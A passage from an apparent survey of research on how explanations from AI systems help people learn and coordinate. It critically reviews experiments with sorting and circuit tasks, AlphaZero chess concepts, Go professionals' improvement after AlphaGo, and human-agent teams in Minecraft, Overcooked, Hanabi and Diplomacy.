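The team recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. These 79 were in four groups of 19 or 20. The team scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct order. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 earns 0.657 out of 1, because only the 6 is out of place.

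People who learned merging first did significantly better on the sorting test (p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, or on how much the order of lessons mattered.

Ai and colleagues attribute the effect of order to people building on simple ideas to learn complex ones. But people who learned merging first practised sorting shortly before the sorting test, while the others had the merging lesson in between. They acknowledge that people remember recent material better and that their design can't rule out this explanation. A delay before the final test, or an unrelated task for everyone, would have made the two orders easier to compare.

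The team also argues that explanations led people to better strategies. They compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 versions of known sorting methods. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and had explanations, 7 used something like quicksort, an efficient method, in practice, and 13 did in the test. Answers that used it scored an average of 0.834, compared with 0.729 for the group's other answers (p = .043).

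This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the people who chose quicksort may simply have been better at the task. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number using merge sort rose from 2 to 9 out of 20, so people also found efficient methods without explanations. Those merge-sort answers scored 0.872, and the group's other answers averaged 0.827, about the same as the explained group's quicksort answers.

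Because the learned rules for merging offered no shortcut, Ai and colleagues had predicted that explaining them would not help. The result fits this prediction, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Brief and long explanations

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* examined the same question in 2025 with another task, in which participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing where to test it first. A good test rules out about half the possible faults whatever the result. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, the maximum, while one that divides them one and seven gives 0.54 bits.

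A program learned this strategy as logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations. One group studied these explanations, a second studied short ones written by human experts, and a third learned without any. The researchers then tested everyone on circuits and on two related problems, finding a clog in a water system and finding a number in an ordered list.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference on any of the three tasks among the 144 people analysed (p = .32 for circuits, .85 for water and .41 for lists). The researchers had committed to this analysis in advance.

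The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. In this subgroup, those who read the short expert explanations did better on circuits than those who had none (p = .046), while the longer explanations from language models still made no difference. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations took more effort to understand than the task itself. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but they found it by searching through subgroups after the main result was negative. The trials also came after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who was in the subgroup.

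Language models were bad at judging which explanations would help people. They rated the generated explanations above the experts' templates from the earlier studies, even the templates that had helped people find wins in two in the Island Game. They also gave 6, 8 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation of the circuit strategy that contained a basic error.

### Rules and feature scores for the same position

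The Island Game would suit a direct comparison between rules and feature importance, because the game is so small that both are easy to work out. In the second position above, X can win by taking middle left. The same move leads only to a draw if the corner X is erased, and to a loss if the centre X is erased. Erasing either O changes nothing. With the usual rewards for a win, a draw and a loss, the corner X has an importance score of 1, the centre X has a score of 2, and each O has a score of 0.

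The saliency map would therefore have two bright Xs and two dark Os, almost like the map of the earlier position where X could complete the top row immediately. The scores identify the right pieces in both cases, but they don't show that X should finish a line in one position and make two threats in the other. The rules state this difference directly, and people in the Island Game seem to have learned it.

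That doesn't settle which kind of explanation would teach people more. The rules harmed performance on wins in three, so feature scores could do better there without helping at all. The Island Game and sorting experiments had no group that received feature scores. In the circuit experiment, both groups with explanations also saw highlights on the circuit diagrams during training, so the effect of highlights alone is unknown. The group that saw highlights with the longer explanations did no better than people who had neither.

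## Experts who study the machine's play: AlphaZero's chess and AI Go

In the Island Game, researchers turned a program's strategy into rules and taught them to people who had just learned to play. Professional players often study a strong program with much less help. They look at its moves and the lines it calculated, and try to work out the ideas themselves. Chess grandmasters and Go professionals seem to have learned this way, without feature scores, but it's hard to tell how much of their improvement came from understanding why the program's moves are good.

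The chess studies examine AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained entirely on games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program's network had learned to represent many ideas that chess players already use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that players don't already use and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

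### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. On the way to evaluating a position, the network turns it into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of the lists, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers that is high when the concept is present. They look for such directions in four steps:

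1. Take a position and the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates highest.
2. From the same search, take lines with clearly lower ratings. Some branch off at the first move and others a few moves later.
3. Record the network's numbers after every move of each line.
4. Find weights that give the best line a higher sum than the worse lines at every step, while using as few of the numbers as possible.

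For one pair of lines, the last step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and the worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two sides. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

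Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with these invented values:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better line, step 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse line, step 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Better line, step 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Worse line, step 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Only the first number is higher in the better line at both steps, so the method would put all the weight on it. The two real layers the team searched have 16,384 numbers each. The team picked these layers because AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions there than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). This is only a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human ones.

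To focus on ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the team used positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other.

### Teachable and new

Many of the directions found this way represent concepts that are useless or already familiar. The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another program. For each concept, the team finds positions that fit it and picks a student, an early version of AlphaZero that chooses the same best move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They train the student on some of the positions and test it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

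Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more on new positions of the same kind than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first group also improved more on random positions, so some of the concept's positions may simply have been good general chess training material.

The second filter tests novelty. The team tries to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. A concept passes if AlphaZero's patterns always give the closer match. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

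### Four grandmasters

All four participants had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts without help. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

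| Grandmaster | Before studying the lines | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. The fourth improved by only one puzzle. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gave this player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.

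The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because by the usual formula these results can't produce one below about 0.32. At 0.32, a gain this large would still occur by chance only about one time in 50, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

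It's less certain that the players learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero often rejected the natural move, a player might start looking for stranger moves and score better without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already routinely search for non-obvious moves.

A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions for the same length of time could have settled the question. The team made this comparison with the student programs but not with the grandmasters. Randomly assigning the puzzles prevented any deliberate difference in difficulty, but with only four per concept in each phase, the second set could easily have been less difficult by chance.

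A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, and a player who chose another good move got no credit.

### An idea without a name

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5. Black's pawn advances to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This trades nine points for six by the usual count, but White stands better and would be losing if Black's pawn were not on h6.

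The line of play shows all of this, including why White wants the pawn one square further forward, which highlighting the pawn could not have shown.

It's less clear what idea this position shares with the other puzzles for the same concept. In one of them, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, and one of its lines continues with a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The team describes the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description is broad enough to fit a great deal of good chess. They concede that the common element may not be obvious, and that their method doesn't describe the concept in words. When they tried to relate it to familiar concepts, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which wouldn't be enough to teach it to anyone.

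Leaving out verbal explanations avoided the invented details that language models sometimes add to them, and themed puzzles are a normal part of chess training. But without words, nobody can check whether a player understood the concept or something else that led to the same moves. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, and called the queen move useful but the pawn advance that follows it "not natural". These comments show that the player could follow AlphaZero's plan, but not what the player learned from it and used on the next puzzle.

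The method may also work only for experts. The team chose players at the limit of human chess knowledge because they suspected only such players could learn these ideas from examples. They expect other people would need to be taught differently. A club player shown the same queen sacrifice might learn that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen, but not why.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Researchers studying Go can analyze millions of moves by professionals, rather than about a hundred puzzle answers, but they have no experiment. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) notes that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous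 move.

For the next 19 months, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but not its calculations. Then, in October 2017, a free program called Leela Zero came out, followed by similar programs and study tools. These show each player's estimated chance of winning in any position, how that chance changes if a player departs from the program's best move, and how the game might continue.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the gap between the two events to compare the effect of seeing a program's moves with the effect of seeing its analysis. They had Leela Zero judge 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. The score for each move is

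gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move leads to a 55% chance and the player's move to 51%, the gap is four points. The gap averaged 3.5 points over the whole period.

The gap hardly changed in the months after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after the analysis tools became available, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Between moves 51 and 140, the professionals played no better than before. The researchers suggest that middle-game positions are too complex, and differ too much from one game to the next, for players to find general principles in them.

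Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, also found improvement after a strong program became available. They studied 749,190 moves by professionals from before and after the program's public release. After the release, professionals played better, especially early in the game, and their moves matched the program's suggestions more closely. A 2023 version of the paper also reported fewer and smaller errors. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), summarizing the study in *Computers and chess masters*, report that the improvement passed half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

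A gain of a few points matters because a game has many moves. These gains also reflect learning, since the players chose their moves in official matches without the program in front of them, except when they cheated. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match, and the average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in the same player's other matches. It's impossible to tell from the moves alone whether a player learned a good idea or looked it up, but the main data in the study by Shin and colleagues end in March 2020, before the pandemic moved many matches online.

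### Moves against analysis

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals improved only once they could observe a program's "reasoning processes" and not just its actions. They published this finding again in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It fits Das and Chernova's chess experiment, in which practising with the best moves alone had no detectable effect on later play.

The term "reasoning processes" overstates what the tools show. They give an estimated chance of winning, which is much like a Q-value, and variations, which are lines of play. A player who sees that a move lowers the chance of winning from 55% to 51% still has to work out why.

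The arrival of the tools also changed several other things at once:

- **Choice of positions:** AlphaGo's games were a fixed set, while players could ask Leela Zero about any position, including ones from their own games.
- **Feedback:** Players could find out which of their moves were mistakes, which can help even if they never look at the variations.
- **Practice:** Players could train against an opponent that was stronger than any person and always available.
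- **Time:** Players had by then had more than a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's games, and some of the benefit may have been slow to appear.

The best check on these results comes from Korean professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs. They did not improve, which makes it less likely that Korean Go as a whole was getting better for some unrelated reason. But soldiers probably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents. The comparison therefore supports the view that access to the programs helped, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered.

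Some evidence suggests that practice alone can help. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of chess in the 1980s, when West German players had regular access to chess computers and Soviet players did not. The West Germans improved more. Those early machines played no better than a human expert and probably served mainly as practice opponents. Chess in the two countries also differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

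Bilalić and colleagues' results for chess differ from those for Go. They analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 from 1985 to 2021. Play improved fairly steadily over the whole period, and the neural-network programs of the late 2010s made no significant difference to the best players. One possible reason is that chess players already had superhuman programs to learn from. By the early 2000s, top players admitted that they couldn't beat the best programs running on an ordinary computer. Go professionals had nothing comparable until AlphaGo, and nothing they could use themselves until Leela Zero. Much of the jump in Go may therefore come from gaining access to a stronger player, whatever form its advice took.

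The choice of scoring program also matters. Shin and colleagues scored the moves with Leela Zero, which the professionals were also studying. A player who learned to choose the moves it rated highest would get better scores even where those moves were no better than the alternatives. This can't explain the whole improvement, because a later study found a similar one when it scored moves with another program. Winners also had smaller gaps on average than losers, so the measure does partly reflect how well people play.

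### Understanding or memorising

The later study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covers 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, limited to the first 60 moves of each game. It uses KataGo to score each move as 100 minus the gap between KataGo's best move and the player's. Scores were comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

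The researchers also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their records had contained. After 2016–17, this new move tended to come earlier. It also became better relative to other moves. The regression in the paper gives these differences, in percentage points, from an ordinary move before the change:

| | Before superhuman programs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
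| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the change, players lost about 0.6 points on average when they left known paths. Afterwards, they lost less than 0.1. New moves contributed very little to the overall improvement directly, although the paper's title suggests they caused it. With one new move among the first 60, the extra improvement of about half a point on that move adds less than 0.01 points to the average. New openings could still have helped by leading to positions that professionals play better, but the regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues leave cause and effect open.

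They do test whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. Three results count against this:

- About 60% of moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games had already left every earlier game behind.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's best move, the quality of the reply also rose. A player who knew only a memorised sequence would have had nothing to follow at that point.

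The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to their records and treated them as if they had been played before 2016. The rise in new moves hardly changed, so most of the new sequences were not copies of those games.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals only memorised whole openings, but players can also memorise smaller patterns. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in one corner of the board. A game that combines familiar joseki in four corners in a new way counts as new, even though the player knows every part of it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that a later version of AlphaGo dropped some human joseki in favour of its own, and that professionals now study these and play them in top competitions. A player who had memorised one could use it after move 20, or after an opponent's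 unexpected move elsewhere on the board. The memorised move might also be KataGo's second choice, or the favourite of a different program, in which case the first test would not exclude it either.

Go players almost certainly did some copying of the AI programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the programs as ubiquitous in serious study, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' moves have matched the programs' much more often since 2017. But copying and understanding are hard to separate in Go. A memorised joseki is useful only if the player can judge when it suits the rest of the board, and a player who copies a move often enough may eventually work out its purpose.

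A better test would randomly assign professionals to study the same positions for the same length of time. One group would see only the program's moves, a second would also see the chances of winning, and a third would see the variations as well. Testing all three groups on new positions without the program would then show what each addition taught them. Historical data can't replace this test, because after 2017 nearly everyone who had access to one of these kinds of information had access to all of them.

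### A change in style

Professionals may also have changed the kind of positions they are willing to play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much different parts of the board depend on each other. They placed a stone at a random empty point and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. If the forecasts for two areas tended to change together, they linked the areas. The link is stronger when the areas are close, and it also depends on how many empty points adjoin the stones and how much territory is in dispute.

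The team calls the overall result "strategic tension" and measures it by the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many areas are linked to many others. Two areas joined by a link of strength 0.1 have a tension of 0.1, while three areas all linked to one another at that strength have a tension of 0.2. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting the others.

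Professional games after 2016 had consistently more tension than games from 2000 to 2015, and came closer to the level in Leela Zero's games. High tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Random play produced the most tension for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters because they leave many small fights unresolved. Modern professionals seem to create tension differently, since their captures and the distances between their moves are close to the programs' and far from beginners'.

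In games from tournaments between programs, moves tend to be further from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones. Modern professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures, so they are not simply imitating where programs place their stones.

The evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim that AI teaches people to handle this complexity. Players' error rates still rise steadily through the later middle game as fights accumulate, so players may have become more willing to enter complex positions without becoming much better at playing them. That would fit the earlier finding that professionals improved in the opening but not between moves 51 and 140.

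AlphaGo alone also does not easily explain the timing. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to an earlier generation of Go programs. Those programs were still weaker than the best professionals, so the players who first changed their style were probably not learning it from superhuman play.

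## Playing and deciding with an agent that explains itself: Minecraft, Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Grandmasters and Go professionals can study a program's analysis for as long as they like, but someone playing alongside an agent has to read its explanations during the game. Even an accurate explanation slows the team down if reading it takes longer than working things out from the screen. Another problem is that people who get advice on a move can copy the agent and do better whenever it is right, whether or not they understand why.

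### Building a house in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials such as wood and stone, craft them into tools and parts, and build with them. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), a person and an agent worked together to build a house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft some items, and it left spare materials in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The two could not exchange messages, though the person's screen also showed the game from the agent's point of view.

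The agent used two small decision trees, one to guess what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the other to choose its own next job based on that guess and facts such as the amount of wood in the chest. The researchers wrote both trees by hand as stand-ins for trees that a program might learn, so a learned strategy could be harder to explain.

There were three displays:

- **No explanation:** only the two views of the game.
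- **Status:** short phrases giving the current output of the trees, such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood".
- **Decision tree:** the trees themselves, with the branches in use highlighted.

In a first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, stopping every two minutes to answer questions. The explanations made no significant difference to answers about the current state of the game, such as how much wood was in the chest. Both explanations helped people answer questions about what the agent could do and what information it used, and the tree helped more than the status phrases. Only the tree significantly improved people's predictions of the agent's behaviour.

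A second experiment measured team performance with 30 participants who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each participant built the house alone, then three more times with the agent, once with each display, in random order. They believed they were meeting three different agents, but it was the same one every time. Half saw explanations based on both trees, and half saw only the tree that determined the agent's next job.

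The solo building times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices, although nobody was new to the game.

| Players | Comparison | Team's building time | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Status against no explanation | Shorter | < .05 |
| Novices | Decision tree against no explanation | No significant difference | |
| Novices | Status against decision tree | Shorter | < .05 |
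| Experts | Either explanation against none | Longer | < .05 |
| Experts | Both trees' output against the agent's choice alone | Longer | < .05 |

Paleja and colleagues suggest that novices could use a short phrase to coordinate with the agent, but that the tree took too much of their attention. Experts could probably predict what a helpful partner would do next, so they learned little from the explanations, which distracted them from building. This would also explain why experts did worse when the display included the agent's guess about their own actions, which they already knew.

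The idea is plausible and fits the war game, where people with the most information ran out of time most often. But people's ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the displays, so there is no direct sign of overload here.

The split between novices and experts also needs to be confirmed in a second experiment. The researchers made it after finding that solo speed was related to team speed, and then ran several comparisons on small groups. The evidence that explanations slowed experts down is only just significant (p is about .044, calculated from their test statistic). The researchers also don't report in the text how many minutes the teams gained or lost, which is what a designer would most want to know.

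Still, the two experiments together illustrate that an explanation can help people understand an agent without improving team performance. The decision tree was the best display for answering questions about the agent, but it made neither group significantly faster. People also rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate with the tree than without an explanation.

### Seeing the agent's next moves in Overcooked

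Overcooked is a cooking game for two. In the simplified version that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced, players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The kitchens are cramped and two players can't stand on the same square, so partners who misjudge each other's routes get stuck.

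Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, gave players a forecast of the agent's next three actions, drawn as arrows on the kitchen floor. The agent itself was an ordinary neural network that produced one action at a time and had no plan to show. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the first one from records of its play, both with a copy of itself and with other programs of varying skill. Training adjusted the second network to make this sum as large as possible:

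Σᵢ log Fᵢ(yᵢ | H, s)

Here, s is the current situation, H is the recent history of the game, and yᵢ is the action the agent took i steps later. Fᵢ is the probability the predictor gave that action. The sum covers the next three steps and is highest when the predictor gives the agent's actual actions probabilities close to 1.

The 87 participants were split into three groups: one saw these predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained only with copies of itself and one trained with a variety of partners. The predictions raised the team's score in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, the players had little to coordinate, because one could put onions in the pots while the other served the soup, and their paths hardly crossed.

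Random arrows did not improve scores, so the benefit came from the information in the predictions, not just from having something extra on the screen. The predictions helped even though their accuracy with human partners ranged from 60% to 87%, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

The tests probably overstate how certain the improvement is, because they treat 430 games with each agent as independent even though each person played about five of them. The result is still the best evidence in this group of studies that information about an agent can improve a team's performance.

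However, the arrows don't show why the agent chose those actions. The game ran at five steps per second, so three actions cover only 0.6 seconds, which is enough to see which way the agent is about to turn. Naming the next action did little to help people identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man, but a player trying not to block a doorway needs to know the agent's next action and doesn't need to know its goal.

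People who saw the real predictions also felt better able to predict the agent's intentions than people in the other two groups. Their teams scored more than those of people without predictions, but they did not rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient. In Minecraft, by contrast, people gave better ratings to an explanation that did not save time.

### Spoken and written messages

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, explained their Overcooked agent's behavior with words instead of arrows. A manager network chose one of 12 subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup", and a worker network carried it out. The manager's choice could therefore serve as an explanation without a separate predictor.

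In early trials, people couldn't keep up with a message at every step. The final system sent one at most every six seconds, when one of these things happened:

- The person was in the agent's way.
- The agent had chosen a subtask that the team needed to finish a soup.
- The agent had walked a long way since the last message.
- The agent had switched to a new subtask.

A typical message began "Now I'll" and ended with the subtask. Fourteen people saw the messages as text at the bottom of the screen, ten heard them in a synthetic voice, and fourteen received no messages. Each person played four 80-second games in one kitchen.

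| | No messages | Text or speech | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 114 | .136 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 points | 9.3 points | .087 |

Neither difference is significant. The 11-point gap in average score is worth about half a soup. Calculated from the published figures, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the messages runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about four. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for players like these, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Fernandes and Sardinha see a parallel with the experts in Minecraft, but they had too few inexperienced players to test whether novices would benefit.

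They also suggest that the messages may have helped people adapt to the agent faster. But the results are equally consistent with the messages putting people off at first and then mattering less as people got used to them. Together, the average scores and rates of improvement imply that the group with messages went from about 100 points to about 128, while the group without them went from about 118 to about 132. The experiment also had no final game without messages to test for learning.

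Speech had one clear drawback, which was a weaker bond with the agent. On a seven-point scale, people who heard the agent rated their bond with it at 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who were sent text and 4.65 for those who got no messages (p = .003). This difference remained significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. Text may have done less harm partly because people overlooked it, as one player noticed the messages only in the last game.

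Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made people expect the agent to stick to the job it announced, which it couldn't guarantee. The manager selected the subtask again at every step, so the agent could announce one job and start another a moment later. One participant complained about this. Other causes are possible, since only ten people heard the voice and its quality depended on their browser.

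A truthful report of the agent's current choice can thus be a poor guide to what it will do. The manager's subtask was part of how the agent made its decision, whereas the predictor in the study by Wang and colleagues had no access to the agent's workings. But the predictor learned from what the agent went on to do, and a partner needs to know that more than how the agent decides. The arrows were also on the part of the screen people were already watching. The two studies used different agents, kitchens and participants, so we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

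### Advice as weights in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to lay down cards in the right order, but each player sees everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of tokens to give each other clues about their cards, and regain a token by discarding a card. Programs that train only with copies of themselves often develop private conventions that confuse human partners, such as using a clue to mean something unrelated to its literal content.

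Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, built an agent that uses 12 factors people are known to consider, such as whether a move plays a useful card. The value of an action is

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂h₁₂

Each h is the expected effect of the action on one factor, and each w is the weight the player gives to that factor. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so the 12 weights are its whole strategy. They are more useful than single-move importance scores because they have a direction and apply in every situation.

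The researchers fitted one set of weights to the recorded decisions of a human player and another to success in games between copies of the agent. Suppose a player has two clue tokens and must choose between discarding a card that isn't the last of its kind and giving a clue with no particular benefit:

| Option | Human-like weights | Weights for playing with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe discard | 0.1 | 0.8 |
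| Clue with two tokens in hand | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |

The player gives the clue with the human-like weights and discards with the other weights. Advice for moving from the first strategy to the second would be to value safe discards more and care less about having clues to spare.

The method works out such advice from a person's choices:

1. Train an agent to find a strong set of weights.
2. Record what the person does in a number of situations.
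3. In each situation, take the agent's values for the possible actions and change them just enough to put the person's choice first.
4. Find the single change in weights that comes closest to producing all these altered values.
5. Reverse that change and drop the parts that make little difference. The rest is the advice.

The fourth step is a least-squares calculation, which chooses δw to minimise

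‖Hδw − (z − y)‖²

H contains the effects of every action on every factor, y contains the agent's values, and z contains the altered values. The person's advice is −δw, with small changes removed.

Kantack and colleagues have a good reason to recommend changes instead of listing the ideal weights. They first chose weights meant to describe how people play, but had to change them substantially to predict a person's moves. Someone who doesn't know how much they value discards can't do much with a target of 0.8, but they can try to discard more readily.

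The advice may still be wrong about what needs to change. Many different sets of weights lead to the same choices, and a person who misjudges the chance that a card is playable can look like someone with the wrong priorities. In the researchers' test, one weight that started at the correct value drifted away from it.

The learner in that test was a copy of the agent, not a person. The researchers raised the copy's weight for safe discards from 0.8 to 10, then repeatedly applied the recommended changes to it. After 40 rounds, the copy agreed with 68% of 376 decisions that one of the researchers had made in earlier games. Unlike a person, a program can adjust 12 numbers exactly as instructed. The test also measured agreement with a human player, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean better play.

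The study did not show that anyone improved, because nobody played Hanabi after receiving the advice. Yet according to the paper's summary, the technique makes agents easier to explain "while improving human performance".

### Friends and enemies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power before the First World War. Players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so every alliance is temporary. To understand a move, a player has to know how it affects the other six and how they are likely to respond.

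Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, considered feature importance for this and decided against it. In early trials, they found scores for each unit's movement hard to interpret, and the scores did not address how the players affected one another. They developed three other kinds of information, all based on simulating the next turn many times:

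- **Likely moves:** the most common response of each opponent to the proposed strategy, drawn as arrows on the map.
- **Expected results:** how well each of the seven players can expect to do if the player adopts the strategy.
- **Shared interests:** the correlation between two players' results across the simulations.

If Austria's results in three simulated turns are 10, 12 and 14, and Italy's are 9, 7 and 5, their correlation is −1, which marks them as enemies. If Turkey's results are 5, 6 and 7, its correlation with Austria is +1. The measure can mislead, since two players may do well or badly together only because a third is attacking both. But in 30 positions, it matched human players' judgements of who was friendly or hostile better than random rankings did.

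The researchers recruited 26 people who knew the rules and analysed the answers of 23. Each person compared two strategies in each of three positions. In each position, one strategy had a higher expected result according to the model. People rated their willingness to choose each strategy before and after seeing an explanation. The explanation showed likely moves for one position, heatmaps of shared interests and expected results for another, and all of these for the third.

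| Explanation | More willing to choose the model's preferred strategy | Less willing to choose the other strategy | Higher rating of own understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Heatmaps | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| Both | 65% | 57% | 41% |

The last column covers how the strategy would affect friends and enemies. The increase was significant for heatmaps and for both explanations together, but not for likely moves alone. This doesn't show that heatmaps are better, because the percentages represent five people for likely moves, eight for heatmaps and nine for both. Nobody checked whether people could name the effects correctly afterwards.

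Orner and colleagues describe the change in willingness as improved performance at the strategic level. But the "better" strategy was the one their model rated higher, and the heatmaps displayed those ratings. A person who copied the display would count as having improved even if the model was wrong about the position. The shift towards the model's choice after people saw only likely moves is stronger evidence of improvement, because the arrows do not show which strategy is rated higher. Some people may have worked out which was better from the opponents' replies.

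No group looked at the strategies again without an explanation, so extra thinking time could account for some of the change. A stronger test would have people play on from the position, or use a different program to judge their choices. It would also include positions where the explained strategy is a mistake, to see whether people notice.

A second experiment used a small game in which three robbery suspects, played by language models, send each other private messages and then declare one another innocent or guilty. The 33 people in the analysis judged which of two messages a suspect should send. After seeing the heatmaps, they moved towards the model's preferred message in 73% of cases, but reported a better understanding of the messages' influence in only 30%. Many people apparently changed their answer without feeling they understood the effects any better.

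### Move advice for beginners

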